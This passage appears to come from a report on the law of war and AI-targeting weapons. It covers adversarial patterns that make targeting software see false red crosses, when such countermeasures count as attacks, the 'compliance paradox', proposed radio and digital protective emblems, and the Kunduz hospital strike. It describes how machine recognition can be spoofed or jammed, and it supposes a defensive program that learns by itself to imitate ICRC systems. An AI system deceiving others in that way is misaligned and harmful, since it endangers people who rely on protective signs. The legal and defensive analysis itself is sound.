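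The functional reading is more convincing as an account of armies' obligations to one another than as a basis for a criminal conviction. A criminal court would have to reconcile that reading with the words "one or more persons", and courts are usually reluctant to broaden the definition of a crime.

The two readings differ most over a pattern that people would not recognise as an emblem. White, Kwik and Velenczei accept that its user has sent no signal in the ordinary sense, but argue that the user commits the same wrong as with a false emblem if they designed the pattern to make software treat a target as protected and then took advantage of that. The table compares five cases in which the fighters intend the effect and go on to kill enemy soldiers.

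| What the fighters display | Who or what holds fire | Human reading | Functional reading | Misuse of an emblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted red cross | Operator | Perfidy | Perfidy | Yes |
| Painted red cross | Software alone | Not perfidy | Perfidy | Yes |
| Pattern that software labels "medical" | Operator who trusts the label | Probably perfidy | Perfidy | Unsettled |
| Pattern that software labels "medical" | Software alone | Not perfidy | Perfidy | Unsettled |
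| Pattern that prevents detection | Software alone | Not perfidy | Not perfidy | No |

The fourth case may escape both rules if perfidy requires deceiving a human and an emblem has to be something people can see. Price discusses such a sticker, which only a machine would recognize as a red cross. He would leave the perfidy rule unchanged and extend the ban on misusing emblems to images meant to make a machine detect an emblem. That would avoid both the argument about belief and the need to prove that the sticker led to a death. But it would not cover a pattern that makes software label fighters as civilians, because civilians have no emblem.

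The functional reading also covers civilians, but it makes the distinction between perfidy and camouflage depend on which label the enemy's software assigns. Investigators would need the software's records to establish that label, and evidence from the side that used the pattern to show that someone intended it.

Software might also detect civilians who are not there. Kwik describes a system that cancels a strike because it wrongly detects dozens of people on the roof of a military building. He tentatively thinks that causing such an error is not the crime of using human shields, since it puts no real civilian in danger, but that others could reasonably disagree. Such errors still make later reports of civilians on a roof less credible.

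Intent is a further problem if software can discover a deception by itself. Kwik and Wiese suggest that a program defending a military network might learn that ICRC systems suffer fewer attacks and begin to imitate one, though they report no case of this. Such a deception would be hard to call perfidy because nobody intended it, but it could still break the absolute ban on misusing emblems.

### When a countermeasure is itself an attack

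Engineers call a misleading sticker an attack, but the law of war uses the word for acts of violence. Whoever carries out an attack in this legal sense must check that the target is lawful, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. A side that drops a bomb is still the attacker, and still has these duties, when an ordinary countermeasure such as a smokescreen makes the bomb miss.

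Placing a sticker is not violent in itself, but lawyers increasingly accept that an act can be an attack if its effects are violent, as when a cyber operation destroys machinery. Kwik applies this reasoning to countermeasures against AI and argues that whether one counts as an attack depends on what the person using it intended and could foresee.

| What the user wants the enemy's weapon to do | Is the countermeasure an attack? |
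|---|---|
| Fire on its own side | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste its fire, no matter on what | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make errors of any kind | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Fail to recognise the user's fighters | Normally not, though it may be if it seriously impairs enemy operations |

Handing out the turtles was therefore an attack by Beta, carried out through Alpha's guns. Whether or not a machine can have confidence in anything, the attack violated Article 51 of the protocol, which bans making civilians the object of attack, and it may have been a war crime.

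The third row of the table is more controversial. A side that only wants the enemy to waste ammunition may not care whether the shots hit trees or houses. Under Kwik's framework, this indifference does not excuse the user if they could foresee that people would be hurt. The user would then have to take the precautions required of an attacker, such as not using the countermeasure near a town.

Here Kwik goes further than the *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 guide by another group of experts. Under the manual, hackers who gain partial control of a weapon are responsible if they choose its targets or intend it to fire indiscriminately. If they merely foresee indiscriminate fire, the duties of an attacker seem to stay with the weapon's owner. Kwik objects that although the person who placed a misleading pattern knows it is there, the owner often cannot detect it until the weapon has fired, so nobody with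 those duties could protect the civilians.

One of Kwik's own examples shows a difficulty with this. During the Second World War, British false intelligence led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to divert the bombs from military targets, not to destroy homes, but they could probably foresee where some would fall. If foreseeable harm is enough, this deception would seem to count as a British attack, although lawyers have traditionally treated false information as a ruse and the bombing as the act of whoever drops the bombs. Kwik could reply that an army can question an intelligence report but not a pattern it cannot see. That is a difference of degree, since the Germans evidently did not see through the reports either.

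Harm is also harder to foresee the later it might occur. Someone who interferes with a weapon that the enemy may use next month, in an unknown place, can hardly estimate the harm to civilians. Kwik thinks such interference is less likely to count as an attack, though it may still breach the general duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

The framework is most useful when neither side fully controls the weapon. Alpha switched on the guns but did not choose the victims, and Beta influenced that choice without operating the guns. Each could blame the other, and the *Oslo Manual* accepts that it may be impossible to hold either side responsible when they contest control. Kwik's test avoids that result in the turtle case because it depends on what Beta knew and wanted, not on who had control. He concedes that the test may give no clear answer for a swarm of drones that coordinate among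 themselves, if neither side can predict how they will react to interference.

Calling Beta the attacker does not clear Alpha of responsibility either. Kwik holds that an army must monitor its weapons and step in when they endanger civilians, even if the enemy caused the fault. Alpha might also have to explain why an apparent rifle was enough for its guns to fire on someone, since a civilian can carry a rifle without taking part in the fighting. Even if an opponent's countermeasure is not an attack, the opponent may not use it when it will obviously make a weapon fire into a crowded street.

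Proving any of this afterward would be difficult. The user can remove a pattern within minutes, and the records of what the software registered belong to the army whose weapon fired. Kwik suggests inferring intent from how precisely the countermeasure controlled the weapon, and asks armies to keep good records. He expects the framework to help mainly those who want to know their duties before they act.

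### The compliance paradox

An enemy can exploit software that predictably holds fire whenever it detects a red cross. Under what White, Kwik and Velenczei call the compliance paradox, the more reliably a system respects protective signs, the more it exposes its own side to anyone willing to fake them. If the law allowed such deception, armies would be tempted to make their software ignore the signs. Price raised the same concern in 2020, writing that armies might stop using software that distinguishes well between fighters and civilians, or lower its standards.

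Soldiers face the same dilemma, but software could make it worse. Feigned surrender deceives the few people who are watching, whereas a deception that works on one weapon may work on every weapon with the same software. Some lawyers expect machines to be harder to deceive than soldiers because machines feel no pity for the wounded. White, Kwik and Velenczei reply that machines are vulnerable because they apply a rule consistently.

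So far the paradox is a prediction. None of these writers names an army that has weakened its software for this reason, and outsiders do not know whether targeting software recognises emblems at all.

Treating the deception as perfidy would remove the legal incentive to use it, but an enemy willing to break the law could still use it. Price would rather have armies protect their own systems, as they protect their passwords. That works less well for emblems, which must be public and unchanging so that everyone can recognise them. A signal that software can authenticate would be harder to fake than a painted cross.

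The law also limits how an army may respond to such abuse. In 1863, the Lieber Code, written for the Union side in the American Civil War, called the abuse of protective flags "good cause for refusing to respect such flags". Under Additional Protocol I, however, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. Soldiers may return fire at a vehicle marked with a red cross, but they may not target other ambulances because that one was false.

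For the same reason, an army cannot solve the paradox by switching recognition off and firing at whatever the software would have classified as protected. It can withdraw the weapon, restrict it to places where civilians and medical staff are unlikely to be, or have a person check each case. Checking takes time, and the person may have no more information than the software.

Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review the legality of a new weapon before they adopt it. White, Kwik and Velenczei ask how such reviews should deal with manipulation of a weapon's recognition software, but leave the answer to later work. Kwik notes that reviewers can approve a weapon in good faith and still miss a hidden weakness. He argues that commanders may rely on a favourable review but must watch for signs in the field that someone has compromised the weapon. He limits their responsibility to countermeasures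 they could foresee and identify.

A review would have to count both missed and false emblems, as the pass/fail test proposed in Just Security does. If it counted only false emblems, a weapon that ignored every red cross would get a perfect score.

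## Radio and digital versions of the protective emblem

A painted red cross works only if a person or a camera can see it, and nothing in the paint proves that it is genuine. A radio signal works in darkness and cloud, and can carry a code that a machine can check. The law already provides for some signals besides the painted emblem. States introduced a flashing blue light for medical aircraft in the 1970s because nobody can see the cross on a fuselage at night, according to Swissinfo. Additional Protocol I also covers radio signals, and some medical ships and aircraft use them today, according to D'Cunha and Vignati, two advisers at the ICRC.

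Researchers at the German armed forces university in Hamburg want to extend the idea to hospitals on land and have weapons respond automatically. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposed a marking that weapons could detect by radio as well as by camera. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024), funded by the German defence ministry, set out the idea in more detail.

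Their main argument is that many weapons do not check for a painted cross. Some shells fly to a set of coordinates. Another, the SMArt 155, searches for targets and attacks without human confirmation if an object meets two of three criteria (shape, material and temperature), none of which a painted cross changes. Armies also use the same type of armoured vehicle for combat and as an ambulance, so the emblem may be the only visible difference.

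### One hospital, three checks

Suppose a cruise missile is flying towards a hospital. A transmitter at the hospital constantly sends out a radar signal containing its position and a code. The signal travels only one way, unlike ordinary radar, which detects its own echo. The missile receives the signal and uses satellite navigation to work out where it is in relation to the hospital. It then checks a database to see whether a protected facility is at the transmitted position and whether the code is authentic.

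If the database confirms both, the missile sends a radio request to a tag at the hospital, which is a chip that transmits stored data in response. Once the tag responds, the missile breaks off the attack and either leaves the area or destroys itself in flight. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a person could decide whether to break off, either in unclear cases only or in every case.

| Step | What it adds to a painted cross | If it is missing |
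|---|---|---|
| Radar signal | Reaches the weapon from far away, at night and in bad weather | The weapon has no reason to start the other checks |
| Database | Shows that the code is genuine and belongs at that position | The weapon cannot rule out a false signal |
| Radio tag | Confirms at close range that the facility is there | The identification remains incomplete, and a person may have to decide |

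This is a proposal on paper. Hinck and colleagues report no trial and no measured failure rate for any of the steps.

Requiring all three checks makes a false emblem less likely to be accepted but a real one more likely to be rejected. If each check independently works 95 per cent of the time, all three work in about 86 per cent of cases (0.95³), so the exchange would fail for about one hospital in seven. If any one check were enough, the exchange would fail only once in 8,000 cases, but a single false signal could then stop an attack. Referring incomplete exchanges to a person is a reasonable compromise, but a missile without a working radio link cannot reach the database or the person.

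### Range, time and power

Hinck and colleagues expect the radar signal to carry for up to hundreds of kilometres. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, however, so the curve of the Earth limits their range. For a transmitter at height *h*₁ and a receiver at height *h*₂, both in metres, the limit in kilometres is roughly:

range = 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

With the transmitter on a roof 10 metres high, a drone at 6,000 metres could receive the signal from about 330 kilometres away, but a missile flying at 50 metres could receive it only from about 42 kilometres away. Hills and tall buildings would shorten these ranges.

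The last step leaves much less time. A battery-powered radio tag has a range of a few metres to several kilometres, which walls and other radio traffic can reduce. A missile flying at 250 metres a second covers 3 kilometres in 12 seconds, but 300 metres in only 1.2 seconds. In 1.2 seconds, a sideways acceleration of 50 m/s², about five times gravity, would move it only 36 metres off course (½ × 50 × 1.2²), less than the length of many hospitals. The exchange therefore suits slow drones better than fast missiles, unless the tag has a long range or the missile can safely destroy itself.

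A transmitter also needs electricity, and reaching ten times as far takes 100 times the power because the signal weakens with the square of the distance. Hospitals in a war often lose their mains supply. A painted cross keeps working when the generator stops, which is one reason to keep it. Hinck and colleagues also suggest arranging a field hospital's tents or containers in a large cross, which needs no power. Some missiles navigate by measuring the shape of the ground below and comparing it with a stored map, and these could recognise the cross. The layout would work only for such missiles and for hospitals with room for it.

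### Jamming and giving away a position

A pattern painted on a roof cannot alter a radio signal, so the proposal would provide a backup when visual attacks mislead cameras. But Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that someone could block the radar signal with another transmitter, and that weapons would then fail to recognise the hospital as protected.

The signal also reveals the hospital's position to everyone in range. This hardly matters for a large city hospital, whose position is already known, but it matters far more for a camouflaged medical post near the front. Hinck and colleagues therefore advise against long-range transmitters on mobile units and suggest short-range tags or visual emblems, although these protect an ambulance only against a weapon that is already close.

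A database of fixed positions cannot include ambulances, because they move, and paramedics on foot cannot carry a radar transmitter. For paramedics, Hinck and colleagues consider tagging every handheld weapon instead, so that software would treat anyone without a tag as protected. This would also help civilians, who carry no emblem. But manufacturers would have to fit tags to all new weapons and governments to all existing ones, and a soldier with a broken tag would look like a civilian to the software.

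To identify people without a transmitter, the proposal still relies on cameras, with software that would have to recognise red crosses, stretchers, wounds and gestures of surrender in visible and thermal images. Hinck and colleagues cite traffic sign recognition as a model and expect the same kinds of attack. They propose adversarial training as a remedy, which generally helps most against manipulations similar to those used in the training.

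### Who would vouch for the signal

Hinck and colleagues expect the temptation to misuse a radio emblem to be greater than with a painted one, because a false signal could stop an automatic attack. Even if doubtful cases are referred to a person, the pause still gives the side misusing the emblem time to defend itself. Misuse would also be harder to prove. Anyone can photograph a red cross on an ammunition truck, but a radio signal leaves no visible trace, and a drone that breaks off an attack may never report why.

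One proposal is a digital certificate like those web browsers use to check a site's identity. A trusted authority signs a hospital's certificate, and any weapon that stores the authority's public key can check the signature. If the hospital misuses its emblem, the authority can revoke the certificate. The check works without a radio link, but a weapon that has been out of contact for a week could still accept a certificate revoked yesterday. A standard certificate also takes up 1 to 2 kilobytes, while a simple radio tag holds about 1, so engineers would have to shorten the certificate.

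Hinck and colleagues also considered a blockchain, a shared record that no single body controls. They rejected it because it is complex and would not settle the political question of who may use the emblem. They prefer a central, neutral authority and name the ICRC as the obvious choice. That authority could revoke every emblem of a side that cheats. This would deter misuse, but it would also invalidate the emblems of that side's genuine hospitals, which keep their legal protection whatever their army does.

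### A standard that enemies would have to share

The signals have no effect on a weapon that cannot receive them, so every army would have to fit receivers and software to new weapons and refit or retire old ones. Small drones that drop grenades may carry no suitable sensor, and the grenades have none. Hinck and colleagues say that deployment would take "considerable effort" but give no estimate of the cost. They also doubt that all manufacturers and governments would take part.

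Military systems that identify friendly aircraft by radio show that the basic technique works at distances of up to about 1,000 kilometres. But an alliance installs both ends of such a system to protect its own forces. With a radio emblem, an army would pay to equip its weapons to spare the enemy's hospitals, and would have to trust the enemy to do the same. Armies accepted that arrangement for the red cross in 1864, but a painted emblem is cheap and any soldier can recognise it.

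Another obstacle is that the weapon has to transmit to communicate with the tag, which reveals its approach. Hinck and colleagues count this warning as a benefit, since a hospital might have up to 30 seconds to begin an evacuation, but an army is more likely to see it as a reason to switch the function off.

### A signature for computer systems

The ICRC's own project, the digital emblem, would mark computer systems, such as a hospital's servers and network, as off limits to hackers in an armed conflict. It would not identify the hospital building to a drone. The ICRC has stressed that the emblem would not create any new legal protection. Deleting patient data or interfering with medical equipment already violates the law of war, and the emblem would only make the protected systems easier to identify.

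The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains that the organisation consulted states and experts for nearly four years before settling on a design called ADEM (Authentic Digital Emblem). The *ADEM Core Specification* (2026), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, defines an emblem as a signed statement that a system has protection. Under the current requirements, set out in a draft by Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, *Digital Emblems* (2026), the emblem must identify the system it marks by its domain name, the kind of address people type into a browser.

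Verification relies on digital signatures, as it does for roadside radio messages to cars, but the emblem needs two. The hospital's operator signs the emblem, and a competent authority, such as a ministry, signs a confirmation that this operator may use it. Software that finds the emblem checks both signatures. Valid signatures show who vouched for the system, but do not prove that it serves patients.

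*Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) describes two ways to misuse earlier designs, which use a fixed emblem. Someone could copy the emblem to a device not entitled to it, or route an unprotected device's traffic through a protected one. The paper proposes that the device itself generate fresh proof of its status each time.

The emblem is unusual among security systems because attackers have to trust it. In *The Digital Emblem*, Linker (2026), who leads ADEM's design, calls attackers the emblem's most important users. They will look for the emblem only if doing so does not expose them, a requirement that *ADEM* (2023) calls covert inspection. Fainchtein and colleagues explain that if a hospital could detect the check, the emblem would also alert it to attackers. The Hamburg proposal does not meet this requirement because the weapon has to contact the hospital's tag.

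Because checks for the emblem are secret, however, investigators could show after an attack that the emblem was available at the time, but usually not that the attacker had read it. Only the attacker's own records could prove that. According to the draft, a hospital cannot log who checked for the emblem if those checks are to stay secret.

The ICRC disagrees with the role Hinck and colleagues gave it in issuing the emblem. D'Cunha and Vignati write that no international body should control or approve individual uses. The competent authority for each user would decide, as with the painted cross. This avoids a single point of failure and a single target for political pressure. But an attacker then has to decide whether to trust an authority on the enemy's side, and a signature cannot show whether that authority is trustworthy.

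The digital emblem has reached trials. Linker reports that a prototype from ETH Zurich had its first test with NATO in a military exercise in 2025. Swissinfo reports that several national Red Cross societies have also tried it and that the ICRC presented it in Geneva in July 2026. Neither account gives results. Testing will take several more years. Nobody yet knows what the emblem will cost, and some hospitals may be unable to afford it.

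The digital emblem does not yet have a finished standard. The IETF's working group began in July 2025, and a year later the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* listed only one document from the group, a draft of the requirements. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, is working on standards in parallel. The states party to the Geneva Conventions encouraged the project in a 2024 resolution, but the digital emblem is not yet part of the law. They could add it to the technical annex of Additional Protocol I or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that adding the digital emblem to the law would let the rules against misusing the red cross apply fully to it.

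The two projects might eventually converge. The IETF draft includes places and things among the assets that could carry a digital emblem, and mentions a chip attached to an object as a possible later extension. It also requires that the general design not depend on internet access. A weapon in flight would need such a design to verify a hospital's signal.

### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

Hinck and colleagues cite the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, as one reason for a new emblem. MSF had given the hospital's coordinates to the armed forces. Doctors Without Borders, MSF's American branch, says the attack killed 42 people, including 14 MSF staff.

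The hospital had several forms of protection. MSF's internal review (2015) describes agreements with all sides in the conflict and a ban on weapons inside. On 29 September, as fighting spread through the city, MSF emailed the hospital's coordinates again to the US Defense Department, the US army in Kabul and the Afghan government. Both American recipients confirmed that they had passed them on. On 1 October, an American official asked whether Taliban fighters were "holed up" there, and MSF replied that the hospital was full of patients, including wounded Taliban. The day before the attack, staff laid two MSF flags on the roof, in addition to one at the entrance. That night the hospital was one of the few buildings in the city with full electric light.

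The hospital's coordinates reached the American no-strike list but not the AC-130U gunship that carried out the attack. General Joseph Votel, the head of US Central Command, said the aircraft had taken off more than an hour earlier than planned to support troops on the ground, so nobody had loaded the list, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016).

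The list alone might not have been enough. According to CENTCOM (2016), the crew meant to fire at an insurgent-controlled site about 400 metres away and mistook the hospital for it. The crew and the ground commander both believed throughout that the aircraft was firing at the right place. Checking the intended target against the list would have revealed nothing wrong, so the crew needed to check where the guns were actually aimed.

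The reason the markings failed is less clear. CENTCOM's summary omits the flags and which cameras the crew used. An ordinary flag hardly shows in a thermal image, and MSF's flag is not one of the protective emblems. The lights made the building conspicuous but did not identify it as a hospital. Like the Israeli officers who believed that Hamas had taken over an aid convoy, the crew also already had an explanation for what they were seeing.

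The last safeguard was to telephone the military. By MSF's account, the attack began between 2.00 and 2.08 am, and at 2.19 MSF staff in Kabul told the international military headquarters that an airstrike had hit the hospital. MSF's New York office called the Defense Department at 2.32. At 2.52, the headquarters replied that it still did not know what had happened. MSF estimates that the firing ended between 3.00 and 3.15, at least 40 minutes after the first call. The American account gives a different duration for the attack, and MSF has asked the military to explain the discrepancy and why nobody called off an aircraft that had lost essential communications.

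Those lost communications connect several of the failures, because without a reliable link the aircraft could not easily receive the missing list or an order to stop. The coordinates and the emergency calls both had to reach the same aircraft, so one fault could defeat both safeguards. This is a common-cause failure, like the one that can make a camera and a map wrong together. CENTCOM blamed human errors and failures of procedure and equipment. Its investigation identified 16 service members for possible discipline. The US commander in Afghanistan concluded that some had broken the law of armed conflict, but the investigation did not classify the attack as a war crime because nobody had knowingly fired on a hospital.

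If the gunship had carried a receiver, a radio signal from the hospital would have reached it without passing through the headquarters and contradicted what the crew believed. But the Hamburg exchange then includes a database query, which the aircraft might have been unable to send. A certificate that the receiver could verify on board would have suited this case better. The ICRC's digital emblem would have made no difference, because the crew was not attacking a computer.

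Neither a list nor a signal protects a hospital from an enemy who means to destroy it, and both reveal its position. In the first version of their paper, Hinck and colleagues name a second hospital, at al-Atareb in Syria, which was attacked in 2021 although its coordinates had been shared. They describe both this hospital and the one in Kunduz as direct targets. For Kunduz, that conflicts with the American finding that the crew did not know what it was hitting.

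The US military's own remedy was to verify the coordinates of MSF's sites and similar facilities in Afghanistan, give MSF a direct line to its command centre, and begin loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off. These measures required no new emblem. An onboard list works without a radio link, but it does not include a field hospital that opens after take-off. A transmitter could mark that hospital within the hour if it had power and the aircraft had a receiver.
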